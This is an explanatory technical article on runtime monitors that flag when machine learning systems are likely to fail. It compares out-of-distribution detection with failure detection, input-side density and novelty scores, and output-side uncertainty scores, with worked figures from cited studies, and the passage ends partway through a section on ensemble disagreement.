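# Output-side and input-side signals for detecting when an AI system is out of its depth

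## What being out of its depth means and where a detector can look

Machine learning systems steer cars, guide robot arms, find runways in camera images and answer written questions, and all of them sometimes meet situations they cannot handle. A runtime monitor is a separate component that runs alongside such a system and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The decision can then pass to a person, a simpler controller or a stronger model, which is called deferral. Nobody has the right answer at the moment of decision, so the monitor relies instead on a number that tends to be high when the system is about to fail.

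Some monitors use unfamiliarity as a proxy for being out of depth, on the theory that a system does badly on observations unlike its training data. Others use signs from the system's own processing, such as an uncertain decision or unusual activations inside the network. The choice affects which failures a monitor catches and how often it interrupts a system that is doing fine.

### Unfamiliar inputs and failed inputs

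Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. An individual input is out of distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the training distribution, whether or not the system handles it well. Researchers mostly distinguish two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the categories stay the same but their appearance changes, for example because of fog, sensor noise or a drawing in place of a photograph. Under semantic shift, the content itself is new. For example, a classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" cannot label a frog correctly.

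Neither definition mentions success. For that, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ the true answer, the scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

An ideal monitor rejects everything outside $\mathcal{D}_f$ and nothing inside it. Different networks have different scopes, so their ideal monitors differ too. An ideal OOD detector, by contrast, depends only on the training data and would be the same for a good network and a terrible one.

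Crossing familiarity with success gives four cases, and a runway-detection experiment by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, makes it possible to put numbers on them. They trained a small object detector on synthetic images of landing approaches and tested it on 2,212 images of runways it had never processed. An image counted as a failure if the detector missed the runway or drew a wrong box, under a fairly strict standard for overlap. As a rough measure of familiarity they took each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flagged the image if any of the four lay in the extreme tails of the training values. The shares of all test images come out as follows:

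| | Handled | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| Unfamiliar | 15.0% | 4.1% |

Most of the failures are in the familiar row, and most of the unfamiliar images are harmless novelty, meaning that the system handles them correctly. The detector failed on about 21% of the unfamiliar images and 20% of the familiar ones, so on this test set the flag carried almost no information about failure. Four summary statistics are a crude measure of familiarity, and a better one would fill the table differently. The results also change when the images are badly degraded. With the heaviest artificial noise, the object detector failed on 81.6% of images, and the familiarity check flagged all of those failures. With the lightest noise, the check again caught all the failures, but it rejected almost every image, including the 68% on which the detector was right.

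Nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" starts. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images in steps, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At brightness factors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, their network's accuracy was 0.937, 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379. It is unclear whether an image at factor 2 is out of distribution (OOD), because it looks different from the training images but the network still gets four in five right. The network also classifies one of their example cats correctly at factor 4 but gets a frog wrong at factor 1. Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD once accuracy on it drops below some cut-off, but that definition depends on the whole set and on one network, so it doesn't help in deciding about a single image. In their view, only the training data are unambiguously in distribution.

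They then tested whether OOD detection is at least a good stand-in for error detection. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks (small deliberate changes that make a network fail). They ran all 27 combinations on two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios.

Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it would reject. New classes are the most favourable case, since every OOD image is then an error by definition. Even so, the median share of errors caught was below 0.93. The errors it missed were on ordinary test images. For altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

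The 0.93 probably makes OOD detection look better than it is, because it depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network with 0.937 accuracy on familiar images is tested on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from new classes. It makes 1,063 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of them, or 94%. If new classes make up only 1% of the images the network processes in use, the same detector catches about 14% of the errors, because most of them are on familiar images.

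Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors pairwise across the 54 scenarios, once on how well they found OOD images and once on how well they found errors, and the results differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the activations of the training data and rejects whatever falls outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at catching OOD images. A developer who relies on an OOD benchmark can therefore pick the wrong monitor. It is less clear how much worse that monitor would be, because the comparison reports significance tests, not effect sizes. Guérin and colleagues also found one easy way to improve a monitor, which is to fit it only on training images that the network classifies correctly. For a simple version of Outside-the-Box, this raised the mean share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision (the share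 of rejections that were real errors) stayed at about 0.68.

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reach a similar position by changing what OOD detection is supposed to do. In their model-specific version, a detector should reject an example if the deployed classifier gets it wrong, whatever the cause, and accept it otherwise. Their experiments show how far this depends on the classifier. ResNet50, a common network trained on the ImageNet photographs, labelled 36.2% of the images in ImageNet-R correctly, a set that shows some of the same classes in other styles. A CLIP model of similar design, pre-trained on much more varied data, reached 60.6%, and a larger CLIP model 87.7%. A detector that rejected all of these images as unfamiliar would be making a mistake nearly nine times in ten with the larger model. (CLIP did not train on ImageNet in particular, so the images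 are "unfamiliar" only by ImageNet's standard. That is arguably another point in favour of the model-specific definition.)

The same split appears in medical data. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a statistical model of the brain recordings alone was good at finding recordings from outside the training distribution, where the classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance, but it gave little indication of which familiar recordings the classifier would get wrong. The classifier's own top probability tracked errors on familiar recordings, except at the very highest confidence values, but was unsuitable for finding unfamiliar ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection did worse at detecting failures, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods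 Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many popular detectors do not really measure unfamiliarity either.

### Following one observation through the system

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup. A policy, meaning the trained network that turns observations into actions, receives a camera image and produces the next movement. A monitor can take a reading at four points:

1. The image arrives. Before the policy does anything with it, a monitor can measure its brightness, say, or estimate how probable it is under a statistical model of the training images. This is an input-side signal: a score computed from the observation alone, without the monitored system's own processing.
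2. The policy's encoder, its first group of layers, compresses the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and later layers transform it further. A monitor can measure how far these numbers lie from those recorded in training. This is an activation signal.
3. The policy produces an action, or a probability for each possible action. A monitor can check how spread out the probabilities are, sample several actions and see whether they agree, or compare the outputs of several models. This is a decision signal.
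4. The arm moves and the next image arrives. If the monitor has a model of the world that predicts the next observation, it can subtract the prediction from what arrived. The difference is the residual.

Activation and decision signals are output-side, because computing them requires the monitored system to process the observation. The residual is neither output-side nor input-side. Computing it requires an action, a prediction and the outcome of the action, so it is available only after the system has acted.

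Other classifications divide the pipeline in much the same way. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) distinguishes input validation, activation inspection and output evaluation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) adds checks against other sensors, such as a laser scanner that confirms the geometry of a scene. According to that survey, the main trade-off is that an input monitor's independence from the network makes it easier to engineer but also makes it hard to predict which inputs the network will get wrong. Activations carry more information about those errors, but there are no good rules yet for choosing which layer to monitor.

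Papers use the term "out-of-model-scope detection" differently. Guérin and colleagues use it for a way of evaluating any monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. Dario and colleagues apply it to every monitor that reads the model's features or outputs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use it more narrowly for a check on whether enough task-relevant features, such as runway edges, are active inside the network. They connect this check to guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, which lists the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation as separate things to monitor. Their check is an activation signal, and a low reading does not necessarily mean that the input is outside the model scope, since the network may still be right.

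One common design is close to the border between input signals and activation signals. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) measure novelty with random network distillation. They train one network to imitate the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on data from successful runs. The novelty score is the gap between the two networks' outputs, which is small for observations like the training ones and grows for new ones. They call this score observation-based, but both networks contain a frozen copy of the policy's own encoder, so it measures novelty in the policy's embedding and not in the raw image. That makes it an activation signal. If the encoder maps a strange image and an ordinary one to the same embedding, no score computed from the embedding can separate them. Römer and colleagues chose the embedding because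 they consider anomalies there more indicative of failure than anomalies in raw observations. Dario and colleagues make the same distinction between input and activation signals, because an anomaly in a model's features may come from a strange input or from the model's misreading of a normal one, and the score alone cannot show which.

Control engineers use "input" and "output" the other way round. For them, the input is the command that goes into the machine, and the output is what the sensors measure. In a cruise control example from University of Illinois course notes, the throttle setting is the control signal and a sensor measures the speed of the wheels. An input-side signal, in the sense used for monitors, therefore reads what a control engineer would call the machine's output.

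### From a score to an alarm

All of these signals are just numbers until someone picks a threshold. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which evaluates alarms on language model responses, describes a typical procedure. Whoever deploys the monitor fixes an error budget, for example false alarms on at most 5% of good responses. The threshold is then the lowest value that stays within the budget on a validation set, and it remains fixed from there on. Where a high score means trouble, lowering the threshold catches more failures and also raises more false alarms. (Some monitors score safety instead, as in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), and then raising the threshold has this effect.)

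The false alarm budget holds only for data similar to the validation data. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that operate a computer. When the monitor was applied unchanged to agents that use a frontier model for planning, its scores were still somewhat useful, but its false alarm rate tripled, even though such a monitor is meant to cope with changed conditions.

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. Recall is the share of real failures that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful cases that do. An alarm that goes off at random on 20% of cases has a recall of 20% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so a monitor should be judged by the gap between the two. In the runway experiment, the familiarity check had a recall of about 20% and a false alarm rate of about 19%, which is barely better than random. A monitor reading activations from the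 network's last layer before the output had the same recall with a false alarm rate of about 8%. But it did much worse on degraded images, catching only about 6% of the failures under the heaviest noise.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a score's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect separation. In an OOD benchmark the positives are unfamiliar inputs, while in failure detection they are failures, so a score can have an excellent AUROC on the benchmark and a poor one on failures. Averly and Chao use "positive" for examples the detector should accept, so a "false positive" in their results is a wrong answer that the detector accepted.

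*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* explains that the ROC curve does not depend on how common positives are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors across datasets, but it does not show what share of a detector's positive calls are right, which an operator needs to know. In a simulation in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, a classifier that found half of all positives was right in 75% of its positive calls when the classes were balanced, and in only 25% when positives were rare.

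The arithmetic gets worse at the failure rates one would hope for in a deployed system. Suppose a system fails in 1% of cases, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, which sounds quite good. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are failures and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 are successes and it raises a false alarm on 495. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90, or about 15%, are real. In general, with failure rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false alarm rate $F$,

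$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 15% to 17%. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% recall, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.9%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-generated images and finds that, if 1% of images are synthetic, only about 13% of one combined detector's alerts would be correct.

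Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a stronger model takes a second look, six unnecessary checks for each real failure may be well worthwhile. A car usually responds by handing control back to the driver, which is hazardous when there is little time to react, or by braking hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway. Even a much higher share of real alarms can be too low. *RESCUE* (2026) examines a monitor for a robot policy that failed in 13.7% of its runs. The monitor caught 87.9% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 7.25%, so about two thirds of its alarms were real. Given when the alarms came and the drawbacks of acting on them, the monitor would have been a net benefit only with a false alarm rate below 1.01%.

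## Novelty in what the system observes

The familiarity check in the runway experiment used only brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. For a more thorough check, a developer can fit a separate model to the observations in the training data and use it to score each new observation. Neither step uses the monitored system. In the formulas below, $x$ is the observation as a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and a high score $s(x)$ means the observation is unfamiliar.

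### Distance from the training data

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) compares a new observation with stored training examples. It measures similarity with a kernel, often $k(x_i, x) = \exp(-\gamma\|x_i - x\|^2)$, which is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training gives each example a weight $\alpha_i$ (zero for most of them) and sets a cut-off $\rho$ that leaves a small, chosen share of the training data outside the boundary. The score is

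$$s(x) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x),$$

and a positive value means that $x$ lies outside. A close relative, support vector data description (SVDD), encloses the training data in a sphere. As *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes, anything farther from the centre than the radius counts as an anomaly. According to *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025), both methods scale poorly and struggle with complex, high-dimensional data. Raw pixels are a bad basis for distances anyway, since a slight movement of the camera changes nearly all of them.

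Deep SVDD therefore trains a neural network $\phi$ to turn each observation into a shorter list of numbers first. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the procedure. The developer trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it) on normal data, and takes the average of the compressed versions as the centre $c$. The rebuilding half then goes, and further training pulls the compressed examples towards $c$ by minimising

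$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l \|W^l\|_F^2,$$

where the second term keeps the network's weights $W$ small. The score of a new observation is its squared distance from the centre, $s(x) = \|\phi(x; W) - c\|^2$.

Training uses only normal observations, so this objective does not push unfamiliar ones away from the centre. A network that mapped every input to $c$ would make the first term zero and detect nothing. Even without such a collapse, the sphere can contain large regions with no normal data, as *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out. An unfamiliar observation that falls in one of these regions is classified as normal.

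### Errors in copying and predicting

An autoencoder can also serve as a detector by itself. If $e$ is the half that compresses and $d$ the half that rebuilds, the score is the reconstruction error

$$s(x) = \|x - d(e(x))\|^2.$$

The idea is that the compressed version is too small to hold everything, so the network learns to copy what is common in the training data and copies other things badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this assumption fails. Suppose a linear autoencoder is trained on points close to the line $y = x$, with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and reduces each point to its position along that line. It rebuilds the point (1000, 1000) perfectly, so the score is zero, while the ordinary point (0.5, 0.6) gets a higher score. Bouman and Heskes also found perfectly reconstructed anomalies far from the normal data in practice.

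Random network distillation, which Römer and colleagues apply to a robot policy's embedding, works on raw observations too. If $\Phi^T$ is the fixed random network (the target) and $\Phi^P$ the network trained to imitate it (the predictor), the score is

$$s(x) = \|\Phi^T(x) - \Phi^P(x)\|^2.$$

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced the method to reward game-playing agents for reaching new places. In a small test with handwritten digits, a predictor was trained on zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on that other digit fell as the number of examples rose. The paper also raises the objection that a powerful enough training procedure might find a predictor that matches the target on every input, which would make the score zero everywhere. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists a milder version of this problem among the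 method's drawbacks, namely that the signal fades as the predictor generalises. The signal also depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the prediction error as an unnormalised distance that does not correspond to a count of earlier visits, so a threshold has to come from validation data.

### Probability as a measure of familiarity

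A density model estimates how probable each observation is under the training distribution, and the score is $s(x) = -\log p(x)$. This looks like the most principled option. Unfamiliar observations should be ones that the training distribution rarely produces, so they should receive low probability. (For continuous data $p(x)$ is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and the difference matters later.)

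Normalizing flows are convenient for this because they compute $p(x)$ exactly. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image $x$ into a list $z$ of the same length, trained so that familiar images come out looking like standard Gaussian noise. The density follows from

$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\mathcal N}(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

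In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They scored images in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher density. CIFAR-10 images that the model had not trained on averaged 3.46, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. With 3,072 values per image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density around $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A detector that flags low-density images would do far worse than chance here.

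The same problem occurred with other datasets and models. A Glow model trained on images of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way. Averaging over five Glow models did not fix the problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single constant colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

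Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the pixel values. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less around them, so they sit near the middle of the region that the model covers, where density is highest. Turning images greyer, which reduces their spread, raised their likelihood. The analysis relies on a crude approximation and a simplified flow, but other work is consistent with it. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, and in a smooth image each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, whatever the image shows.

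Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put this in a more general form. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ a foreign one and $P_\theta$ the model. Then

$$\mathbb E_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb E_Q[\log p_\theta] = D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta) - D_{KL}(P\|P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Detection requires the left side to be positive. The first divergence measures how badly the model fits the foreign data, so a worse fit increases the left side. But $H$ is entropy, roughly how varied and unpredictable the data are. If the foreign images are much simpler than the familiar ones, $H(Q) - H(P)$ can be negative enough to make the whole left side negative.

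Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy explanation directly by adding faint random noise to the house numbers. As the noise increased, AUROC rose to nearly 1. A real detector cannot add noise only to foreign images, so they used a separate pre-trained network to compare each image with stored training images, and added more noise to the less similar ones. This worked on ten pairs of datasets. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow model only the noise. In that case, the pre-trained network is presumably doing the detecting, and the flow model only measures the amount of noise.

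### Probable images and typical images

A model can give the highest density to images that it never generates. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) discusses an example that amounts to tossing a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ sequences have 75 heads and only one has 100, so in practice the result is always a mixture of heads and tails.

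Density behaves the same way in high dimensions. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, yet almost every sample lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ away from it, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. Grey is the densest point, but samples never look grey. They come from a region called the typical set, whose members all have a log-probability close to the average.

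Their typicality test therefore raises an alarm when the density is unusual in either direction:

$$\left|\,-\log p(x) - \hat H\,\right| > \epsilon,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data and $\epsilon$ comes from resampling familiar validation data. For a batch of observations, the test averages $-\log p$ over the batch first. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and false alarms on 1% of familiar batches, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten.

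A runtime monitor usually has to judge one observation at a time, so the results for batches of ten are less useful than they look. Ten consecutive video frames could form a batch, but because they are nearly identical, they carry much less information than ten independent images. The test also misses foreign data whose average likelihood is close to that of the training data. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave almost the same likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images as to faces, so no threshold could separate them. With CIFAR-100, a similar but more varied dataset than CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each.

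*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that a simple image can lie in a region of high density that is so thin it holds almost no probability. The paper therefore supplements likelihood with an estimate of the number of directions in which the model's data can vary around an image, and sets a threshold for each. This worked much better than likelihood alone.

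### No score catches every shift

Zhang and colleagues prove that improvements of this kind cannot make a detector work on every foreign distribution. For any score computed from a single observation, the detector does no better than random guessing on some foreign distributions, even if it has perfect knowledge of the training distribution. This is because the score reduces thousands of numbers to one, and some foreign distributions differ from the training distribution only in the information that is lost.

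For example, the familiar data might follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. The foreign points could come from the same Gaussian, with the sign of the second coordinate flipped whenever the two signs differ. Every foreign point then lies in the upper right or lower left quadrant, which is easy to see in a plot. But flipping a sign doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, and here the density depends only on that distance. The density scores therefore have exactly the same distribution for familiar and foreign points, and every threshold gives the same alarm rate on both. The typicality test also fails, because it uses only the density. A score that checked whether the signs agree would detect this shift but miss others.

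A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about which shifts will occur. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that density is the best possible detector if foreign data are spread uniformly over all possible inputs. But images made of uniformly random pixels look like television static, which a car's camera is unlikely to record on a new road. Likewise, a high benchmark score is evidence about how a detector performs on the foreign datasets in that benchmark and others like them.

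Zhang and colleagues also reject typicality as the explanation for the house numbers. In the coin example, replacing one sequence of 75 heads in the typical set with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, so being small and probable does not single out the typical set. They think it more likely that house numbers have zero probability among CIFAR-10-like photographs and that the models get this wrong. Even a tiny error can make foreign images more probable than familiar ones. If there are a million equally likely familiar images and a hundred foreign ones, a model that moves slightly more than 0.01% of its probability evenly to the foreign images makes each of them more probable than any familiar image. It still generates a foreign image only about once in 10,000 tries.

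Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, take the other side and start from the gap between a model's typical set and its region of high density. The disagreement is hard to settle because, as Zhang and colleagues concede, nobody can test whether the two kinds of image never overlap. The entropy formula is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' view, because a model that gave foreign images zero density would make $D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)$ infinite, which no difference in entropy could outweigh. Trained models are not that accurate in regions where they have no data, and they don't need to be in order to generate better images.

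### What newer generative models change

Image generators have improved greatly since 2018, but their raw likelihoods are still poor detectors. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a flow model on CIFAR-10 with flow matching, a current method for training image generators. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 against house numbers and 0.496 against celebrity faces. Typicality, applied to single images, reached 0.790 on the house numbers but only 0.421 on the faces, and the images it ranked as most unusual were CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have a similar bias. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that they give their highest densities to blurry and cartoon-like images, although the training data contained no cartoons. A more accurate density model is also not necessarily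 a better detector. Zhang and colleagues treated one Glow model as the true distribution and partly trained a second on samples from it. The second was less accurate but slightly better at separating samples of the first from celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the first.

More progress has come from using the models differently. Bomatter and colleagues run their flow backwards to turn an image into noise. If the image is familiar, the 3,072 resulting numbers should look like independent draws from a bell curve, and standard statistical tests can check the shape and the independence. This method raised AUROC to 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for faces. The method still has trouble with familiar images that contain large plain areas, because the model leaves visible patches in the noise where those areas were.

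Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, work with diffusion models. A common score adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the image, lets the trained denoiser $D$ remove it, and measures the error:

$$s(x) = \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|D(\alpha_t x + \beta_t \epsilon,\, t) - x\|^2\right],$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ set the mixture of image and noise at each noise level $t$. Javid and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose the familiar images form two groups and the foreign ones lie halfway between. Under heavy noise the denoiser cannot tell which group an image came from, so its best guess is the average of the two, which is where the foreign images are. It then restores foreign images better than familiar ones. Their own detector, DUO, adds a measure of how strongly the denoiser's internal features change when the image changes slightly. These features belong to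 the detector and not to the monitored system, so DUO is still an input-side signal.

They compared detectors on twelve pairs of image datasets. The table gives AUROC for some of them, with the familiar dataset first in each pair:

| Score | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-100, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.484 |
| Typicality | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.464 |
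| Denoising error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.496 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.544 |

The classic failure on house numbers is largely gone, but all four are close to chance when the familiar data are CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar data are faces. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, which is too slow to check every frame of a video individually. Some near-perfect results may also be artefacts. Bomatter and colleagues report that another diffusion-based detector separated CIFAR-10 from faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, but only 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurs images, and the detector had apparently learned to detect the blur.

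### Errors to expect

Even a very good novelty detector will raise alarms on harmless novelty. The noise test by Bomatter and colleagues distinguished JPEG-compressed images from the originals with an AUROC of 0.97 and brightened ones with 0.82. These images differ from the training data, but many classifiers can handle mild compression, and the network that Guérin and colleagues tested still performed fairly well when brightness was doubled. A more sensitive detector will flag more of these harmless changes.

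A novelty detector will also miss most of the system's errors on familiar inputs if those inputs look no more novel than the ones the system gets right. In that case, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs catches only about 5% of the errors on them. Most failures in the runway experiment were errors on familiar inputs. *GradPCA* (2025) proposes counting an input as in-distribution only if the model classifies it correctly. This definition is close to the model scope, but an input-side signal contains no information about the model.

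The third error is failing to detect an important change when it covers only a few pixels or words. Most of these scores are sums or averages over the whole observation. Suppose a 4-by-4 patch in a CIFAR-10-sized image changes so that each of its pixel values takes twice as many bits to encode as usual, about 6.9 instead of 3.46. The patch holds 48 of the 3,072 values, so the average for the image rises by only 0.05 bits, less than the average gap of 0.08 between CIFAR-10 images that Glow had trained on and those it had not. A traffic light that has turned red can easily fill a smaller share of an image than this patch does. Similarly, inserting a "not" into a long instruction barely changes a score that averages over words, such as the perplexity of a conversation.

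A detector can avoid some of this dilution by keeping the errors for each region separate. In *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, generative models located the anomalies that had made another model fail to outline the liver correctly in medical scans. But a detector that raises an alarm whenever any one region looks strange has many more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold for each region.

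## Uncertainty in what the system decides

A decision signal comes from the network's own answer, so in principle it can avoid flagging harmless novelty and still catch errors on familiar inputs. A classifier that handles brightened photographs well will still give one class nearly all the probability, so the monitor doesn't raise an alarm. On a familiar but confusing photograph, the classifier may split the probability between two classes, and the monitor can flag it. But systems sometimes give confident answers when they are out of their depth, and the monitor then misses the errors.

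### Scores from a single output

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Five common scores can be computed from the logits alone. The table defines them, with signs chosen so that a higher value means more uncertainty. $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits, and the last two columns show the scores for two example sets of logits.

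| Score | Formula | (8, 2, 1) | (4, −2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | $1 - \max_k p_k$ | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Margin | $-(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})$ | −6 | −6 |
| Entropy, in bits | $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Highest logit | $-\max_k z_k$ | −8 | −4 |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | −8.003 | −4.003 |

Subtracting 4 from every logit lowers the highest logit and raises the energy, but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that the overall size of the logits helps show whether an input is familiar, since training lowers the energy of familiar examples. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a highest probability of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, a threshold on the highest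 probability accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones on average across six datasets, while a threshold on the energy accepted 33%. AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and fell slightly on house numbers.

The highest logit works better than the highest probability when there are many similar classes, because softmax spreads the probability among them and can make a familiar photograph look uncertain. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, tested this with a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. The average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.76 with the highest probability and 0.86 with the highest logit. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the two were almost equal. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes using the average gap between the highest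 logit and all the others, a measure related to the margin.

For errors on familiar images, the ranking reverses, and the highest probability works better than the highest logit. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured the error rate among the answers that a monitor lets through, averaged over all thresholds. On CIFAR-100 it was 7.0% with the highest probability and 8.8% with the highest logit. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the figures were 6.2% and 9.0%. Presumably a network is more likely to be wrong when two similar classes score almost equally, which lowers the highest probability but not necessarily the highest logit.

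They also found that at the usual 32-bit precision, very high probabilities round to exactly 1, so the monitor can no longer rank them. For one very accurate network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

### Scores from several outputs

A single output does not show whether a slightly different network would have given the same answer, so some methods collect several outputs for the same input. An ensemble gets them from a group of networks that developers train separately, from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. Monte Carlo dropout gets them from one network by randomly switching off some of its units on each pass. A monitor can average the outputs and apply any of the scores above to the result, or measure how much the outputs differ.

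In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, many systems also estimate the value of a situation, which is the future reward they can expect from it. With $M$ estimates $V_m(s)$ for situation $s$ and their average $\bar V(s)$, the disagreement is the standard deviation

$$U(s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(V_m(s) - \bar V(s)\right)^2}.$$

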